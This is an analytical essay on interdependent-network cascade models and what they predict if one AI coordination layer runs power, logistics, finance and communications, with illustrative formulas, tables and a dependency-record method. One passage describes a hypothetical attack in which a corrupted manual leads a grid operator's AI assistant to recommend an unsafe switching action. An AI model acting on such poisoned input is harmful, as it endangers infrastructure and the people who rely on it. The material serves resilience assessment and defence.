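# What cascade models predict when a shared AI coordination layer couples separate infrastructures

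## Cascades, dependency links and the shared AI layer

A cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes further failures. For example, a power line trips, its load moves to other lines, some of those overload and trip too, and a phone mast loses power because the substation that fed it has failed. Until about 2010, researchers mostly modelled cascades within a single infrastructure, but since then they have also modelled infrastructures that depend on one another. AI raises the question of whether large failures become rarer or more common when one AI system helps to run power, logistics, finance and communications at once.

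A shared AI layer is an AI system, or a set of agents built on one model, that advises or controls several infrastructures at once. It could detect trouble in the power grid and slow the freight terminals before they lose power, but it could also spread trouble from the grid to the terminals.

Parts of such a layer already exist. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to running energy grids, transport and communications, and that it also needs power, water and telecoms, so the dependence is mutual. The software company Kraken sells an operating system whose AI agents automate the delivery of electricity, gas, water and telecoms. More than 40 utilities in 27 countries license it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and by June 2026 Kraken (2026) reported more than 90 million customer accounts. Kraken is only a partial example because its system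 does not control a region's grid, freight, payments and phones together.

For a fuller one, take a region with four infrastructures: power, logistics, finance and communications. Each has 1,000 nodes, and each node has on average four links to others in its own network. A proposal would put one AI layer over all four. (The region and its numbers are illustrative.)

### Nodes, links and the giant component

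A network model reduces an infrastructure to nodes, such as substations or routers, and links between them. A connectivity link lies inside one network and carries its service, as a power line or a data cable does. A dependency link runs between networks and makes a node in one fail, or work worse, when a node in the other fails. The giant component is the largest connected part of a network, and many models treat it as the part that still works.

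An example with eight nodes shows how these fit together. Four power nodes, P1 to P4, form a star, with lines from P2 at the center to each of the other three. Four communications nodes form a chain in the order C2, C1, C3, C4. Each power node and the communications node with the same number depend on each other. For example, P1 supplies C1 with electricity, and C1 carries the control signals for P1.

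Now P1 fails. This does little damage within the power network, because P2, P3 and P4 are still connected. But C1 loses its electricity and fails too, and it was C2's only connection to the rest of the chain. C2 drops out of the giant component, so its partner P2 fails. P3 and P4 were connected only through P2, and a lone node does not count as working, so both fail. Their partners C3 and C4 fail with them, and the loss of one node at the edge of the grid has caused all eight to fail.

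Parandehgheibi and Modiano (2013), in *Robustness of Interdependent Networks*, give a similar example with four substations and three routers. Their rule is a little closer to engineering practice. A substation works if it has a path to a generator and a connection to a router, and a router works if it has a path to a control centre and a connection to a substation. Losing one substation stops all seven nodes in four steps. If the substations do not depend on the routers, the same loss stops no other substation.

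### The two-network model

Most of this work started with the model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in Nature in 2010). The motivating case was power grids and their control networks and, in later accounts, the Italian blackout of 2003. The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Connectivity links join nodes at random inside each network. Every node in A has exactly one partner in B, chosen without regard to how well connected either is, and if one partner fails, so does the other.

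1. Remove a random share of the nodes in A, and their partners in B.
2. In A, drop every node that is no longer in the giant component.
3. Drop the partners of those nodes in B.
4. In B, drop every node that is no longer in the giant component, and then drop its partner in A.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when a full round removes nothing.

What is left is the mutual giant component, a set of nodes that hang together in A and whose partners hang together in B.

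Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, found a compact formula for the size of this remainder. Let p be the share of nodes that survive step 1, k the average number of connectivity links per node, and P the share of nodes still working at the end. For a single random network,

P = p[1 − exp(−kP)]

and for two fully dependent ones,

P = p[1 − exp(−kP)]²

The bracket is the probability that a node has at least one link into the giant component. A node in a single network has to survive the initial damage and have such a link. With two networks its partner needs one as well, which is where the square comes from. (Each further network raises the power by one and makes the system more fragile.)

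The square also makes the collapse abrupt. Suppose k = 4 and the giant component has shrunk to 1% of the nodes, so the bracket is about 0.039. In a single network, a component of that size can sustain itself if p is about 0.255, so as damage increases the working part can shrink gradually to zero, passing through 5%, 1% and 0.1%. In two dependent networks, the bracket squared is about 0.0015, so a component of 1% could support at most 0.15% of the nodes, which could support far less again. The pair therefore cannot keep a small working remainder, and it either stays largely connected or collapses completely.

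With the region's average of four links per node, the two formulas give these results for very large networks:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two fully dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

At low damage the two columns are close, so a test that removed 10% of the pair's nodes would give little reason to worry. The exact threshold for the pair is p = 2.4554/k, which here is a loss of 38.6% of nodes. At that point 1.2564/k of the nodes, or 31%, still work, and any further loss makes them all fail. A single network keeps working until p = 1/k, a loss of 75%. In a region with only 1,000 nodes per network, the threshold is less sharp. Buldyrev and colleagues show that the uncertain zone around it narrows with the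 square root of the number of nodes, so in such a region it would be a few percentage points wide.

They also found that dependence between networks reverses the effect of hubs on resistance to random failures. A single network with a few very well-connected nodes and many poorly connected ones withstands random failures better than a network with evenly spread links. When two networks depend on each other, the uneven design is weaker than an even one with the same average number of links. A hub in A may have a partner in B with only one link, and when that partner fails, the hub fails too.

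Near the threshold, a collapse can also take time to become visible. Physicists have built a laboratory version of the model from two thin superconducting layers, in which current provides the connectivity and heat passing between the layers provides the dependency. Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024), in *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, changed the current to just past the critical value and found that the resistance stayed almost level for up to thousands of seconds before it jumped. During that plateau, each segment that switched state caused, on average, exactly one segment in the other layer to switch. Small samples produced too little heat to couple the layers strongly, so they changed gradually. The experiment confirms the mechanism, though in a material far simpler than a grid. If infrastructures behave in the same way, a region could be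 well into a cascade while its dashboards still show steady readings. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, interpret the plateau more hopefully, as time to stop the cascade with few resources.

The propagation rate, m, is the single-infrastructure counterpart of the number that Gross and colleagues measured. It is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes in the same infrastructure. If m is below one, each initial failure leads on average to 1/(1 − m) failures in total, counting itself, which is two failures at m = 0.5 and ten at m = 0.9. If m is one or more, only the size of the network limits the average.

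Full dependence is the worst case, and two quantities describe weaker dependence. The coupling fraction, q, is the share of an infrastructure's nodes that are linked to the shared layer. If the layer serves 600 of the region's 1,000 power nodes, q is 0.6. Tolerance, α, is the probability that any given link of a node survives when a node it depends on in another network fails. The two-network model has q = 1 and α = 0.

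Lowering the share of dependent nodes helps, but how much depends on geography. Valdez and colleagues report that in random networks, collapse becomes gradual again below a critical share. In square lattices, which stand in for networks laid out on a map, any share above zero gave an abrupt collapse when dependency links could join places at any distance. Lattices with only short dependency links failed gradually.

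*The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which long-range heating could stabilise superconducting layers, because heat that spreads further arrives weaker. An instruction from an AI layer does not weaken with distance, so the lattice models are probably the better guide to how long reach affects a shared layer.

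### Three families of model

The two-network model is topological, meaning that it records only which nodes are connected to which. In models of this family, the order of failures does not affect the outcome, and the mathematics is often exact. These models do not include how much a line carries or how close it is to its limit.

Load-shedding models, also called sandpile models, give each node a capacity and add load one grain at a time. A node that exceeds its capacity topples and passes its load to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. Most cascades are small and a few are enormous, as with real blackouts.

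Physical-flow models solve the equations that govern the service itself, such as the power-flow equations for a grid. When a line trips, its current shifts to every parallel path, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away rather than adjacent. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) argue in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* that any study of a grid coupled to its control network must use the power-flow equations.

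A simple check suggests that the topological results should not be taken very literally. The two-network formula predicts that both networks will collapse when a single node fails if they average fewer than 2.4554 links per node. Real grids are near or below that threshold. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses data on two neighbouring grids in the southeastern United States that average 2.40 and 2.91 links per node, and a standard model of the Polish grid averages 2.42. Yet grids routinely lose single nodes without a general collapse. This is partly because they are not random networks, but they also do not depend on their control systems in the all-or-nothing way that the model requires.

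In a 2020 review, Valdez and colleagues, including Buldyrev himself, warn against applying the model directly to a power grid and its remote-control system. A power node does not need to belong to one giant component, and operators sometimes split a grid into islands on purpose to stop a cascade. *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010) calls the one-to-one coupling somewhat unrealistic and the failure rule very specific, but accepts that the model demonstrates what catastrophes are possible. It seems right to use the model to show a mechanism, without treating its thresholds as forecasts.

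The model families can disagree about whether coupling makes cascades worse, as well as by how much. In the two-network model, more coupling always makes them worse. In the sandpile model of Brummitt and colleagues, a few links between two networks make the largest cascades in each of them rarer, because each can pass load to the other, but too many links make them more common again. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) compares a topological model and a physical-flow model of the Polish grid, coupled to a communications network. As coupling increased, robustness fell steadily in the topological model but rose steadily in two of the three designs tested in the physical-flow model. The exception was the design where generators and loads trip the moment their communications node fails.

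Much of this disagreement arises because modellers let links carry different things. In the two-network model, a dependency link carries only failure, so adding links can only do harm. In the physical-flow model of Korkali and colleagues, links also carry measurements and instructions, which a control centre uses to relieve overloaded lines. Valdez and colleagues likewise accept that if faults in a control system never cause faults in the grid, adding the control system can only make the grid more robust.

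The effect of a shared AI layer therefore depends heavily on what happens under loss of control, when the layer stops sending commands and equipment keeps its last setting or a local default. That outcome depends on the fallback, which is how an infrastructure runs when the shared layer is unavailable or operators have switched it off. Losing the layer is the first failure of a cascade unless there is a good fallback, in which case the region loses only the help the layer was giving.

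### Six ways a shared layer can matter

- The coordination benefit is that a layer with readings from every infrastructure can cut load, reroute goods or restore a link before an overload spreads.
- A new dependency arises when equipment comes to rely on the layer, which itself relies on the power and communications it helps to run.
- A wrong command, which engineers call misoperation, is an instruction that causes or worsens a failure while the layer is working.
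- In a common-mode failure several systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw, without one failure causing the next, and buying from several AI suppliers may not prevent it, because apparently independent systems often share infrastructure and data, according to research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen covered in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).
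- Herding occurs when many agents act alike at the same moment because they react to the same signal or to each other, as when every depot in the region orders fuel on the same forecast.
- Isolation is lost when the layer bridges the separate software, suppliers and control rooms that used to keep a failure inside one infrastructure.

The models described so far cover only part of this list. The two-network model includes a dependency but no benefit from it. The physical-flow model of Korkali and colleagues includes both the benefit of coordination and the risk of dependency, but its control centre has no faults of its own, and it has only one decision-maker, so it cannot represent herding.

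## Recording what each infrastructure takes from the layer

Proposals for a shared layer can look alike on paper and carry very different risks. In one region the layer might send the grid's control room a demand forecast each morning, and in another it might open and close the breakers itself. An assessment should therefore begin with a dependency record, a table that gives five facts about each infrastructure:

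1. what the layer does there: whether it forecasts, advises a person, sets limits that people and other software must respect, or issues commands to equipment;
2. what share of the nodes it reaches, which is the coupling fraction q;
3. how long the infrastructure runs without the layer before service gets worse;
4. who can override the layer, and how quickly;
5. what the layer needs in return, such as electricity, data links, cloud computing and working payments.

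If the layer does several jobs in one infrastructure, each job needs its own row.

The count should include every node that would behave differently if the layer stopped or made a mistake, whether or not software is installed there. For example, a forecasting tool may run on a single computer in the control room, but if the dispatch plan based on its forecast sets the output of every power station, counting only that computer would leave out all the stations the tool affects.

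The running time gives a rough value for tolerance, α. If nine in ten of the layer's outages end within four hours, an infrastructure that can run for four hours without the layer will get through about 90% of outages unharmed, so α is about 0.9. The match is imperfect because modellers usually draw the outcome for each link separately, whereas in a long outage all the links to the layer would fail together. Operators should measure the running time by switching the layer off in an exercise, since staff who have relied on it for years may be slow at the manual procedure.

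An override counts only if it works in time. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, proposes measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment. This includes the time people need to notice the problem, check the alert, get approval, act and confirm that the action worked. If this takes ten minutes and the layer can send a damaging command in one second, an engineer using the override can limit the damage but not prevent it. The override should also work without the layer's network and login system.

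The fifth entry records what the layer in turn depends on from the infrastructures. After a roundtable of about 70 executives and engineers, Stanford University's Bits & Watts Initiative concluded that using AI in the power system and supplying power to AI are no longer separate questions.

### Advice and direct control in 2026

Utilities mostly use AI for advice. New York is the best place to check this, because its regulators launched an audit on September 17, 2026 of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The order gave utilities 60 days, until mid-November, to file an inventory of every use, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Updates will follow twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

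The known uses of AI by New York utilities are modest. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Utility Dive adds that the New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation, and that National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up connection capacity for large customers. None of these uses involves an AI system operating a substation. But regulators noted that the extent of AI use remains unclear, and they worry about hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

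New York's inventory will not record dependencies. The order defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes both a program that sorts drone photographs and one that switches power lines. An assessor would have to distinguish between them. The order also covers only three kinds of utility, so the inventory would not show whether the grid shares a component with a bank or a freight company.

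Other evidence from the power sector is consistent with this. Sandia Lab News (2026) describes a tool that detects and locates threats for utilities' security operators with 95% accuracy and leaves the response to them. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports that utility leaders at a 2026 industry conference described a measured approach to AI in critical grid operations, with human oversight. Energy Central's *The Digital Rust*, an opinion post, calls AI agents that carry out whole workflows virtually non-existent in utilities. That is probably too strong, given how many utilities license Kraken's software.

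Some uses are harder to classify. Utility Dive reports that utilities already apply deep learning to demand response (getting customers to shift or cut their consumption) and to combining many small batteries and solar panels into one resource. Both change what equipment on the grid is doing. If software sends the signals without a person approving each one, the record should list the use under commands, even if the supplier sells the software as a forecasting product.

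The US government is funding tools that would go further. The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that President Trump launched in November 2025, funds AI to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new grid connections and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). The individual projects still seem mostly advisory. One team will build an AI that assesses stresses such as extreme weather and suggests solutions to grid operators, according to KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026). Another tool helps developers find errors in their applications to connect to the grid. Grid operators say 80% to 90% of these applications are deficient, POWER Magazine reports. Much of the programme is research, and universities lead 168 of the 278 first-round awards across all fields while companies lead 19,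 according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

An assessor should record what is in use and leave out what a company has only announced. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide to AI readiness for utilities and grid operators, cites cross-industry data in which only 5% of AI pilot projects delivered lasting value.

As far as public reporting shows, no single AI layer yet controls power, logistics, finance and communications together, and Kraken, a partial example, comes closest. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence that no such layer exists, because hardly anyone has looked. The News International, for example, describes New York's reporting rule as one of the first of its kind in the country. Not every sector is as cautious as utilities. In finance, programs have placed orders for decades without a person approving each one.

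Advice can also have the effect of a command. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a grid operator's AI assistant consults manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of those documents, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The engineer on duty is short of time and accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Neighbouring systems come under more stress, and other tools reuse the same wrong information. Because human approval may not stop an unsafe action, the record for advisory systems should include how often staff reject the advice and whether they have the time and information to judge it.

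Many utilities may be unable to supply a record of what they take from the layer. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one expert's judgement, but if it is right, AI advice could contribute to an outage without the utility ever finding out that it had. Past outage data would then understate the rate of wrong commands, so a low count in a supplier's proposal would be only weak evidence that the rate is low.

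### Finding shared parts behind separate products

The record also has to show which parts products from different AI suppliers share. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and run a system, including training data, model weights, software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels. The record should have a separate line for each of five parts: the base model, the cloud region (the group of data centres that hosts the product), the data feeds, the update channel and the login service.

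The method is to list these parts for every product and then read across the list by part. Take a grid operator, a freight company, a bank and a phone company that each chose a different supplier (all entries are illustrative):

| Part | Grid operator | Freight company | Bank | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A | B | C | D |
| Base model | Model 1 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1 |
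| Cloud region | East | East | East | West |
| Main data feed | Weather service | Weather service | Market prices | Weather service |
| Update channel | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C | Supplier D |
| Login service | Service X | Service X | Service X | Service X |

Three of the four systems run on one base model, so they may make the same mistakes, and three would lose service if the eastern cloud region failed. The top row alone shows neither dependency, so the four systems look independent there. The login service is the most worrying entry because all four depend on it. If it failed, engineers might be unable to sign in to the systems they would use to override the AI.

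Suppliers will not always disclose these parts, and some may not know them. An AI bill of materials lists a system's components and where they came from, but Thapa and colleagues consider such inventories still immature, so operators cannot count on seeing every dependency. Thapa and colleagues also warn of shadow AI, where employees use tools that nobody has approved or documented. A purchasing contract can require the supplier to name each part, say who can change it and explain how to roll a change back. Exercises can reveal some of the dependencies that no supplier mentioned. For example, the grid operator can block the login service for an hour in a test environment and see which functions stop.

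Some shared parts may spread through public programmes. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) reports that partners have committed more than $800 million in support to the Genesis Mission, including access to cloud infrastructure and foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to many tasks). Brookhaven Lab leads a $14 million project to develop foundation models for the electric grid. Sharing these models could give small utilities tools they could not build alone. Tools with different names and owners would then have a common origin, which the owners should record from the start.

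The systems of the four companies in the table already share parts, so a proposal to move them to one shared layer should be compared with that current arrangement. Comparing it with four fully independent systems would overstate the harm it does.

### Cross-system propagation and bounded deployment

Much of what the record should catch falls under a category that Thapa and colleagues call cross-system propagation, the spread of AI-related failures beyond the system where they began. It is one of five dimensions in their framework, next to new attack and defence capabilities, the routes by which attackers get in, the loss of human control, and the capacity to respond. They describe four mechanisms:

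- Software creates links between infrastructures that do not appear on a map of cables and pipes. For example, someone manipulates a demand forecast, the grid operator schedules the wrong generation, protective relays trip, and several systems lose power.
- Failures can move at the speed of automation. Physical failures often spread over hours, which gives operators time to respond.
- A flaw in one base model or supplier can affect every operator that relies on it.
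- Protective systems that use AI can amplify a disturbance, either because an attacker exploits the way they make decisions or because neighbouring systems reinforce each other's reactions.

The mechanisms are plausible, but there is little evidence for them so far. The team assigned 157 of the review's 226 sources to attack and defence capabilities and only 23 to cross-system propagation. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of observing such cascades and caution that counts of published sources don't show how often incidents happen. The framework also gives no probabilities, so it is more useful as a checklist for the record than for comparing proposals.

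The category is in one respect too broad for a forecast, because it also includes common-mode failures, such as those caused by a flaw in a shared base model. Cutting the links between two infrastructures would not stop these failures, so an assessor should separate them from failures that travel along a link.

The main remedy in the framework is bounded deployment, in which operators limit an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage one error can do. They give it narrow permissions, place other software between it and the equipment, isolate it from systems it does not need, keep a way to undo its actions, and require a person's approval for some steps. Thapa and colleagues recommend this as the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions.

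Each restriction changes an entry in the record. If the layer may only read data and make suggestions, its function is recorded as advice instead of commands. Fewer connections reduce q. A limit on the size of an action reduces how far a bad instruction can reach without changing q. Suppose the layer serves 600 of the region's 1,000 power nodes, but no instruction may change more than 50 of them before an engineer confirms the result. Then q is still 0.6, but a single bad instruction reaches at most 5% of the grid. The record should therefore list the largest number of nodes that one instruction can change, next to the number that the layer serves. A layer that waits for approval will sometimes act too late to stop an overload, so an assessor should apply the same restrictions when estimating the benefits.

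### The example region

A completed record for the region with four infrastructures could look like this. Every entry is illustrative, and the layer reaches the same share of nodes in each infrastructure to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Infrastructure | What the layer does | Nodes reached | Runs without it for | Who can override it | What the layer needs from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Commands switches and batteries | 60% | 30 minutes | Control-room engineer, in 2 minutes | Electricity for its data centre |
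| Logistics | Advises on routes and delivery times | 60% | 2 days | Depot manager, at once | Fuel for backup generators, spare parts |
| Finance | Sets limits on payments | 60% | 4 hours | Bank's duty officer, in 15 minutes | Payments to cloud and energy suppliers |
| Communications | Commands the rerouting of traffic | 60% | 1 hour | Network control centre, in 5 minutes | Data links to every site |

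The rows need to be read together. Suppose a grid fault cuts power to the layer's data centre, which has generator fuel for 24 hours. The layer keeps working, and the freight terminals can deliver more fuel. If the same fault also cuts power to phone masts that have no batteries, the layer still works, but its commands no longer reach the substations, and the grid has 30 minutes before service gets worse. Batteries at the masts would then help the region more than a second generator at the data centre.

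The layer itself forms a fifth network, whose nodes are things such as model servers, data stores and gateways. The remaining numbers describe the region before anyone connects the layer, and they are illustrative too:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Nodes in each infrastructure | 1,000 |
| Average links per node (mean degree), in each infrastructure and in the layer | 4 |
| Propagation rate m in each infrastructure | 0.7 |
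| Initial disturbances per infrastructure per year | 10 |
| Share of disturbances that become large cascades | 2% |
| Average failures per disturbance, 1/(1 − 0.7) | 3.3 |
| Large cascades per infrastructure per year, 10 × 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Large cascades in the whole region per year, 4 × 0.2 | 0.8 |

The 2% fits the propagation rate if "large" means about 20 failed nodes or more. This assumes the number of failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.7, the usual choice when many independent failures are each unlikely. Under that assumption, half of all disturbances stop at the first node, and 1.9% reach at least 20. A real assessment would take the disturbance count and the propagation rate from the operators' outage records.

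Each infrastructure therefore has a large cascade about once in five years. If the four were independent, two of them would have one in the same week about once in 220 years. Real infrastructures are exposed to the same storms and heatwaves, so this would happen more often even without a shared layer.

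## Modelling the layer as a hub network

In the region's dependency record, the layer and each infrastructure depend on each other. The simplest model of this is a star, with the layer as the central network and power, logistics, finance and communications as four outer networks, each joined to the centre by dependency links. The star leaves out direct dependencies between infrastructures, such as a phone mast's need for electricity, so it covers only failures that pass through the layer.

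### Five fully dependent networks

The formulas for one and two networks are special cases of a law that Gao and colleagues proved for any number of them:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))^n

Here n is the number of networks, including the layer, and the initial damage removes random nodes in one of them. As before, p is the share of nodes that survive that damage, k is the average number of links per node, and P is the share still working at the end.

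To find the threshold, solve the law for p:

p = P/(1 − e^(−kP))^n

This gives p, the surviving share of nodes needed to sustain a working part of size P. With two or more networks, a very small P needs an impossibly large p, as with the 1% component in the two-network example. A large P also needs a large p. Between these extremes, p has a minimum, which is the threshold. If a smaller share of nodes survives, no working part can sustain itself.

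Writing x for kP turns the expression into kp = x/(1 − e^(−x))^n, and setting the derivative to zero gives

e^x − 1 = nx

For n = 1 the only solution is x = 0, where kp approaches 1. For n = 2 the solution is x = 1.256, which gives kp = 2.455. For n = 5 it is x = 2.660, which gives kp = 2.660/0.9301^5 = 3.82. *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2011) reports a threshold of p = 0.76449 for five networks with k = 5, which gives the same value, kp = 5 × 0.76449 = 3.82.

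With the region's four links per node, the results are:

| Networks (n) | k times the critical p | Largest random loss the system survives | Still working just before the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | Shrinks gradually to 0% |
| 2 | 2.455 | 38.6% | 31% |
| 3 | 3.089 | 22.8% | 48% |
| 4 | 3.509 | 12.3% | 58% |
| 5 | 3.822 | 4.4% | 67% |

An isolated infrastructure can lose 750 of its 1,000 nodes before collapsing, but in the five-network star, losing about 45 nodes in any one network would bring down all five. The collapse would also be larger, since two thirds of every network would still be working just before it.

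At the region's propagation rate of 0.7, about 0.18% of disturbances reach 45 nodes. With 40 disturbances a year, the region would collapse completely about once every 14 years. This estimate is crude, because a real cascade hits neighbouring nodes rather than scattered ones. In networks of only 1,000 nodes, the threshold is also spread over a few percentage points, about the width of the whole safety margin.

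The hub's position makes no difference in this model. Gao and colleagues found the same threshold for a star, a line and a branching tree. Under full dependence, a substation, its partner node in the layer and that node's partners in the other three infrastructures all survive or fail together, so they behave like one node with five sets of links.

Making the layer itself sturdier therefore helps only a little. The 2011 paper shows that a network with far more links than the others doesn't count towards n, because it never breaks up and so adds no damage of its own. A perfectly connected layer would reduce n from five to four and raise the tolerable loss from 4.4% to 12.3%, but it would still pass failures from one infrastructure to the next.

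### Sparse grids and the assumption of full dependence

Two fully dependent random networks each need 2.455 links per node to work at all, even when undamaged. The Polish grid tested by Korkali and colleagues has 2.42. In a star of five such networks, each would need 3.82. Real grids work anyway because they are neither random nor fully dependent on their control systems, and an assessor can weigh these two differences separately.

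Randomness accounts for part of the gap. In a random network with an average of 2.42 links per node, about 9% of nodes have no links and another 22% have only one, whereas real substations are always built with at least one line. Gao and colleagues (2011) also studied networks in which every node has the same number of links. They found that if each node has at least three, these networks keep a working state however many of them depend on one another. Nodes with a single link cause most of the fragility. If every node in the example region had exactly four links, rather than four on average, their equations would put the tolerable loss for the star at 29% instead of 4.4%. An assessor should therefore check how many nodes have only one link before giving much weight to the average.

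Real networks that depend on each other tend to have similar layouts, since data cables often follow power lines. If neighbouring substations are paired with neighbouring routers, a single cut isolates the same places in both networks, so a cascade causes less further damage. The review *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) reports that this similarity makes dependent networks more robust. Korkali and colleagues included it in their test by making the communications network a copy of the grid with 10% of the links rewired.

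The assumption of full dependence seems the more serious problem. Utilities design their systems to avoid such dependence, with batteries at control equipment and local settings that hold when the signal stops. Models of physical flow can even reverse the prediction. Gao and colleagues treat their law as a bound, since networks that depend on each other only in part will be more robust. The 4.4% figure is also best read as a bound, calculated for a design with no independent nodes and no fallback.

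### Partial coupling

The most obvious way to relax the model is to let only a share q of the nodes have partners. When coupling is weak, failures still pass back and forth between the networks, but the collapse is gradual rather than abrupt. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, compare this change to the behaviour of a liquid and its vapour, which differ sharply at low pressure but become indistinguishable above a critical point.

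Shao, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Robustness of partially interdependent network formed of clustered networks*, give equations for a star. Suppose the initial damage leaves a share p of the layer's nodes. Let g₁ be the probability that a surviving node in the layer belongs to its giant component, and g₂ the same for an outer network. The shares of nodes that survive both the damage and the loss of partners are then

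x₁ = p(1 − q + q·g₂)^(n−1) in the layer, and

x₂ = 1 − q + q·p·g₁(1 − q + q·g₂)^(n−2) in each outer network.

Each bracket is the probability that a neighbouring network does not disable a node, either because the node has no partner there (1 − q) or because its partner works (q·g₂). A node in the layer keeps working only if none of the four infrastructures disables it, so its bracket is raised to the power n − 1. The working share of each network is x times g.

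Solving these equations for the region, with k = 4 and n = 5, gives the following (illustrative) results:

| Coupling fraction q | Loss of layer nodes at which the layer collapses | How it collapses | Still working in each infrastructure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | Abruptly | 0% |
| 0.8 | 19% | Abruptly | 0% |
| 0.6 | 44% | Abruptly | 26% |
| 0.5 | 62% | Gradually | 40% |
| 0 | 75% | Gradually | 98% |

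The proposal for the region has q = 0.6. At this value, the layer can lose ten times as many nodes before failing as it can under full coupling, but it still fails suddenly. Its working part drops from 15% to zero, and that of each infrastructure drops from 40% to 26%. Failure becomes gradual below a q of about 0.53, so cutting the layer's reach from 600 nodes per infrastructure to 500 (q = 0.5) would make the failure gradual as well as change its size.

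A second threshold lies at q = 0.75. An infrastructure can keep working without the layer only if its independent nodes can form a giant component among themselves, which requires k(1 − q) > 1. Above 0.75, the region's infrastructures fail completely if the layer fails.

Shao and colleagues found that both the robustness of the star and the critical coupling fall as the number of networks rises, so a q that was safe for a layer serving two sectors may not be safe when a third and fourth join. By contrast, Dong, Tian and colleagues (2013), in *Robustness of Network of Networks with Interdependent and Interconnected links*, found that adding links that carry service between networks made a star more robust, because a fragment cut off from its own network could stay connected through another. For example, a freight terminal might be able to use the grid operator's radio network.

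However, 0.53 should not become a design rule, because it comes from random networks, and lattices have no such safe level. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (Bashan, Berezin and colleagues, 2012) compared the two at q = 0.5, with four links per node. The random networks shrank gradually to nothing, but the lattices collapsed while about half of the original network was still working. This is because losing a few more nodes when a single lattice is close to its threshold disconnects a disproportionately large part of it, so even weak feedback from another network is enough to make it collapse.

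Short dependency links protect against abrupt collapse less as more networks are added. In *Robustness of a Network Formed of Spatially Embedded Networks* (Shekhtman, Berezin and colleagues, 2014), two fully dependent lattices collapsed abruptly only if dependency links could span more than about eight lattice steps. With eleven lattices, links of a single step were enough to cause abrupt collapse. An AI layer in a distant data centre has long dependency links however many networks it couples.

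Bashan and colleagues also found that when the hub lattice of a star served only a few outer lattices, they all collapsed together. When it served many, the hub still collapsed abruptly, but the outer lattices could survive. This is because a hub that depends on many networks fails early, while the outer networks are still in good condition and can withstand losing their linked nodes. If the hub fails later, the outer networks are weaker and collapse with it. For the region, this is an argument for switching the layer off early in a crisis, provided the fallback works.

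### Dependence in one direction

So far, the model has assumed that the layer and the infrastructures depend on each other equally. If the layer instead has its own power supply and data links, the infrastructures depend on it but it depends on none of them. The equations of Parshani and colleagues describe this case when one of the two coupling fractions is set to zero.

The layer behaves like a single network, with a working share L = p(1 − e^(−kL)). If every node in an infrastructure has a partner in the layer, a share L of them keep their partners, and the infrastructure behaves like a single network that has lost the rest. It holds together as long as L is above 1/k, or 25% in the region. L falls to 25% when the initial failure removes 60% of the layer's nodes.

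Even at q = 1, making the dependence one-way raises the tolerable damage to the layer from 4.4% to 60%, and the decline is gradual. The number of infrastructures no longer matters in this model, because a failure that starts in one of them, such as the power grid, cannot spread through the layer to the others.

The decline can be gradual even without complete independence. Parshani and colleagues calculated that if two networks, A and B, are equally connected and all of A depends on B, the collapse is still gradual as long as no more than about 21% of B's nodes depend on A. Making four fifths of the layer's servers independent of the grid would therefore bring most of the benefit of complete independence, at least in the two-network case.

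In the example region, the layer's data centre has generator fuel for 24 hours. During that time, the grid depends on the layer, but the layer effectively doesn't depend on the grid. An assessor should therefore model the dependence as one-way for disturbances shorter than 24 hours and as mutual for longer ones.

Many of these papers assume a "no-feedback condition", which means that if substation 7 depends on server 7, then server 7 may depend on substation 7 but on no other substation. Dependence is mutual within each closed pair, not one-way as the term might suggest. The condition keeps failures from spreading along chains in which a substation needs a server, which needs a second substation, which needs a second server.

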